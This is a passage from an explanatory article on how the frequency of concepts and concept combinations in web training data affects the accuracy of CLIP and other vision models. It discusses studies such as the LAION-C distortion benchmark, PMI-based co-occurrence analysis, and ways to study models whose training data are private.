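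Three of the concepts with a count of zero were the red-necked grebe, the SR-20 aircraft and the globe-flower. The 400 million web images very likely include at least one captioned photograph of a red-necked grebe. All three names contain a hyphen, so the program may have missed them because of how it splits captions into words. In a collection this large, a count of zero from an automatic search is weak evidence that a concept is missing.

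### Does rarity cause the low accuracy?

The frequency study is mainly correlational, and the straight lines show averages over many concepts, which hide how much individual concepts vary. Rare concepts may also be harder for reasons other than rarity. Many of the rarest in the study are bird species or aircraft models, which a classifier has to distinguish from similar ones. More examples might help, but a tropical kingbird would be harder to identify than a banana even if both were equally common.

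Udandarao and colleagues found that the trend remained after they removed the 50 million LAION images most similar to a test set, so near-copies do not account for it. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different mix of concepts, so the particular mix in web data does not account for it either.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, give reasons to expect a weaker effect. They ranked ImageNet's classes by frequency in the training data and by accuracy, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. The rankings agreed less for CLIP than for ordinary classifiers, and less still as CLIP's training set grew. This is consistent with the table above, where, with the same network, accuracy rises from the 1–10 band to the highest band by 31 points for CC-12M but by only 19 for LAION-400M.

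Their experiments also suggest why CLIP is less biased towards common classes. An ordinary ImageNet classifier chooses among all 1,000 classes at every training step, so common classes always compete with rare ones. CLIP only matches images to the captions in the current training batch, and a batch of 1,024 covers about 600 ImageNet classes. When Wen and colleagues made an ordinary classifier choose from a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions.

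Class frequency still mattered for large CLIP models on bird species, flower species and satellite images. Rare classes are therefore less of a concern for developers who use CLIP for everyday objects than for those who use it for specialised images.

Neither study counted combinations. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) did so for LAION-400M, using pointwise mutual information:

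PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of captions that contain each concept, and p(a, b) is the share that contains both. If 1% of captions mention dogs and 1% mention snow, 0.01% would mention both by chance. PMI is positive when two concepts appear together more often than expected by chance, and negative when they do so less often.

The researchers generated images of 200,000 concept pairs, each including one ImageNet class, and asked CLIP to identify the class. Accuracy correlated almost perfectly with PMI (r = 0.99), with an 18% gap between common and unusual pairs. The image generator may have drawn unusual pairs badly, which would exaggerate the effect, but the result still suggests that familiar objects in unfamiliar settings are harder for CLIP to recognise, despite its enormous training set.

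### Testing with distortions unlikely to be on the web

Researchers can invent a condition that is unlikely to be in the training data, instead of removing one that is. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) distorts ImageNet photographs in six artificial ways. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with hundreds of geometric shapes. An older test set, ImageNet-C, uses distortions that are common in web images, such as blur and noise.

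The model had to choose among 16 broad classes, so guessing would score about 6%. Nineteen students did the same task after seeing each image for 2.5 seconds.

| Model or person | Average accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best of 58 vision models | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 19.9% |
| Best person | 55.2% |
| Average person | 47.0% |

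The best models therefore recognise many objects under distortions that they have probably never seen. Training set size does not fully explain this, since a network trained on an extended version of ImageNet scored 47.1%, while two CLIP models trained on the larger LAION data scored 36.4% and 42.3%. The heaviest shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object, so some models may also be using the background that remains visible.

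Li and colleagues also trained a large CLIP-based model further on 336,000 distorted images. Before this training, the model was right on 99.8% of the undistorted photographs but averaged 57% on the distorted ones. Afterwards, it averaged 88% on distorted images. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a lack of training on the distortions, not from information the distortions had destroyed.

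The distortions may not be entirely new to the models, since photo mosaics and glitch art exist online. LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is on a standard measure of distance between sets of embeddings (about 70 compared with 40), which makes earlier exposure less likely but does not rule it out.

The 2025 results support the earlier findings that models trained on web images generalise, but still do better on conditions and combinations that their training data covers. The newest general-purpose models in these tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so the results don't establish how large the remaining gaps are in the much stronger models released since.

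### When the training data are secret

Researchers without access to a model's training images can still measure how often it fails under a given condition by collecting labelled images of that condition. Explaining the result is harder, because a model may have seen thousands of snowy stop signs, for example, whether or not it recognises them.

Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in LAION-400M had correlations of 0.63 to 0.76 with those in three other public web datasets, although the developers had collected and filtered the datasets differently. A concept that is rare in all four is therefore probably rare in an undisclosed web dataset too. This inference is less reliable if a company has balanced its data or bought images that are not on the web. Wen and colleagues found that class frequencies in MetaCLIP, whose developers rebalanced its concepts, matched those in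 other datasets less closely.

Models with private training data also did worse on rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set called Let It Wag! from 290 concepts that are rare in public data. One of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on this set. A model trained on WebLI, a private Google dataset, scored 83.4% and 67.3%. These drops could mean that the same concepts are rare in the private data, but they don't prove it, because many of the concepts are also hard to tell apart.

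Udandarao and colleagues collected only images that had appeared online after January 2023, to reduce the chance that a model had trained on them. A photograph taken after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training set, but the set may still have contained thousands of similar scenes. A new photograph therefore does not show that the condition is new to the model.

Outsiders can do more if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues for testing CLIP after selectively removing what it has learned about a condition. This takes much less computation than training a new model without the condition, although traces of the original knowledge may remain. Outsiders can also train the released model further, with and without images of the condition, as they would to diagnose any suspected gap.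 The comparison would not reveal whether the secret dataset contained no examples or too few.
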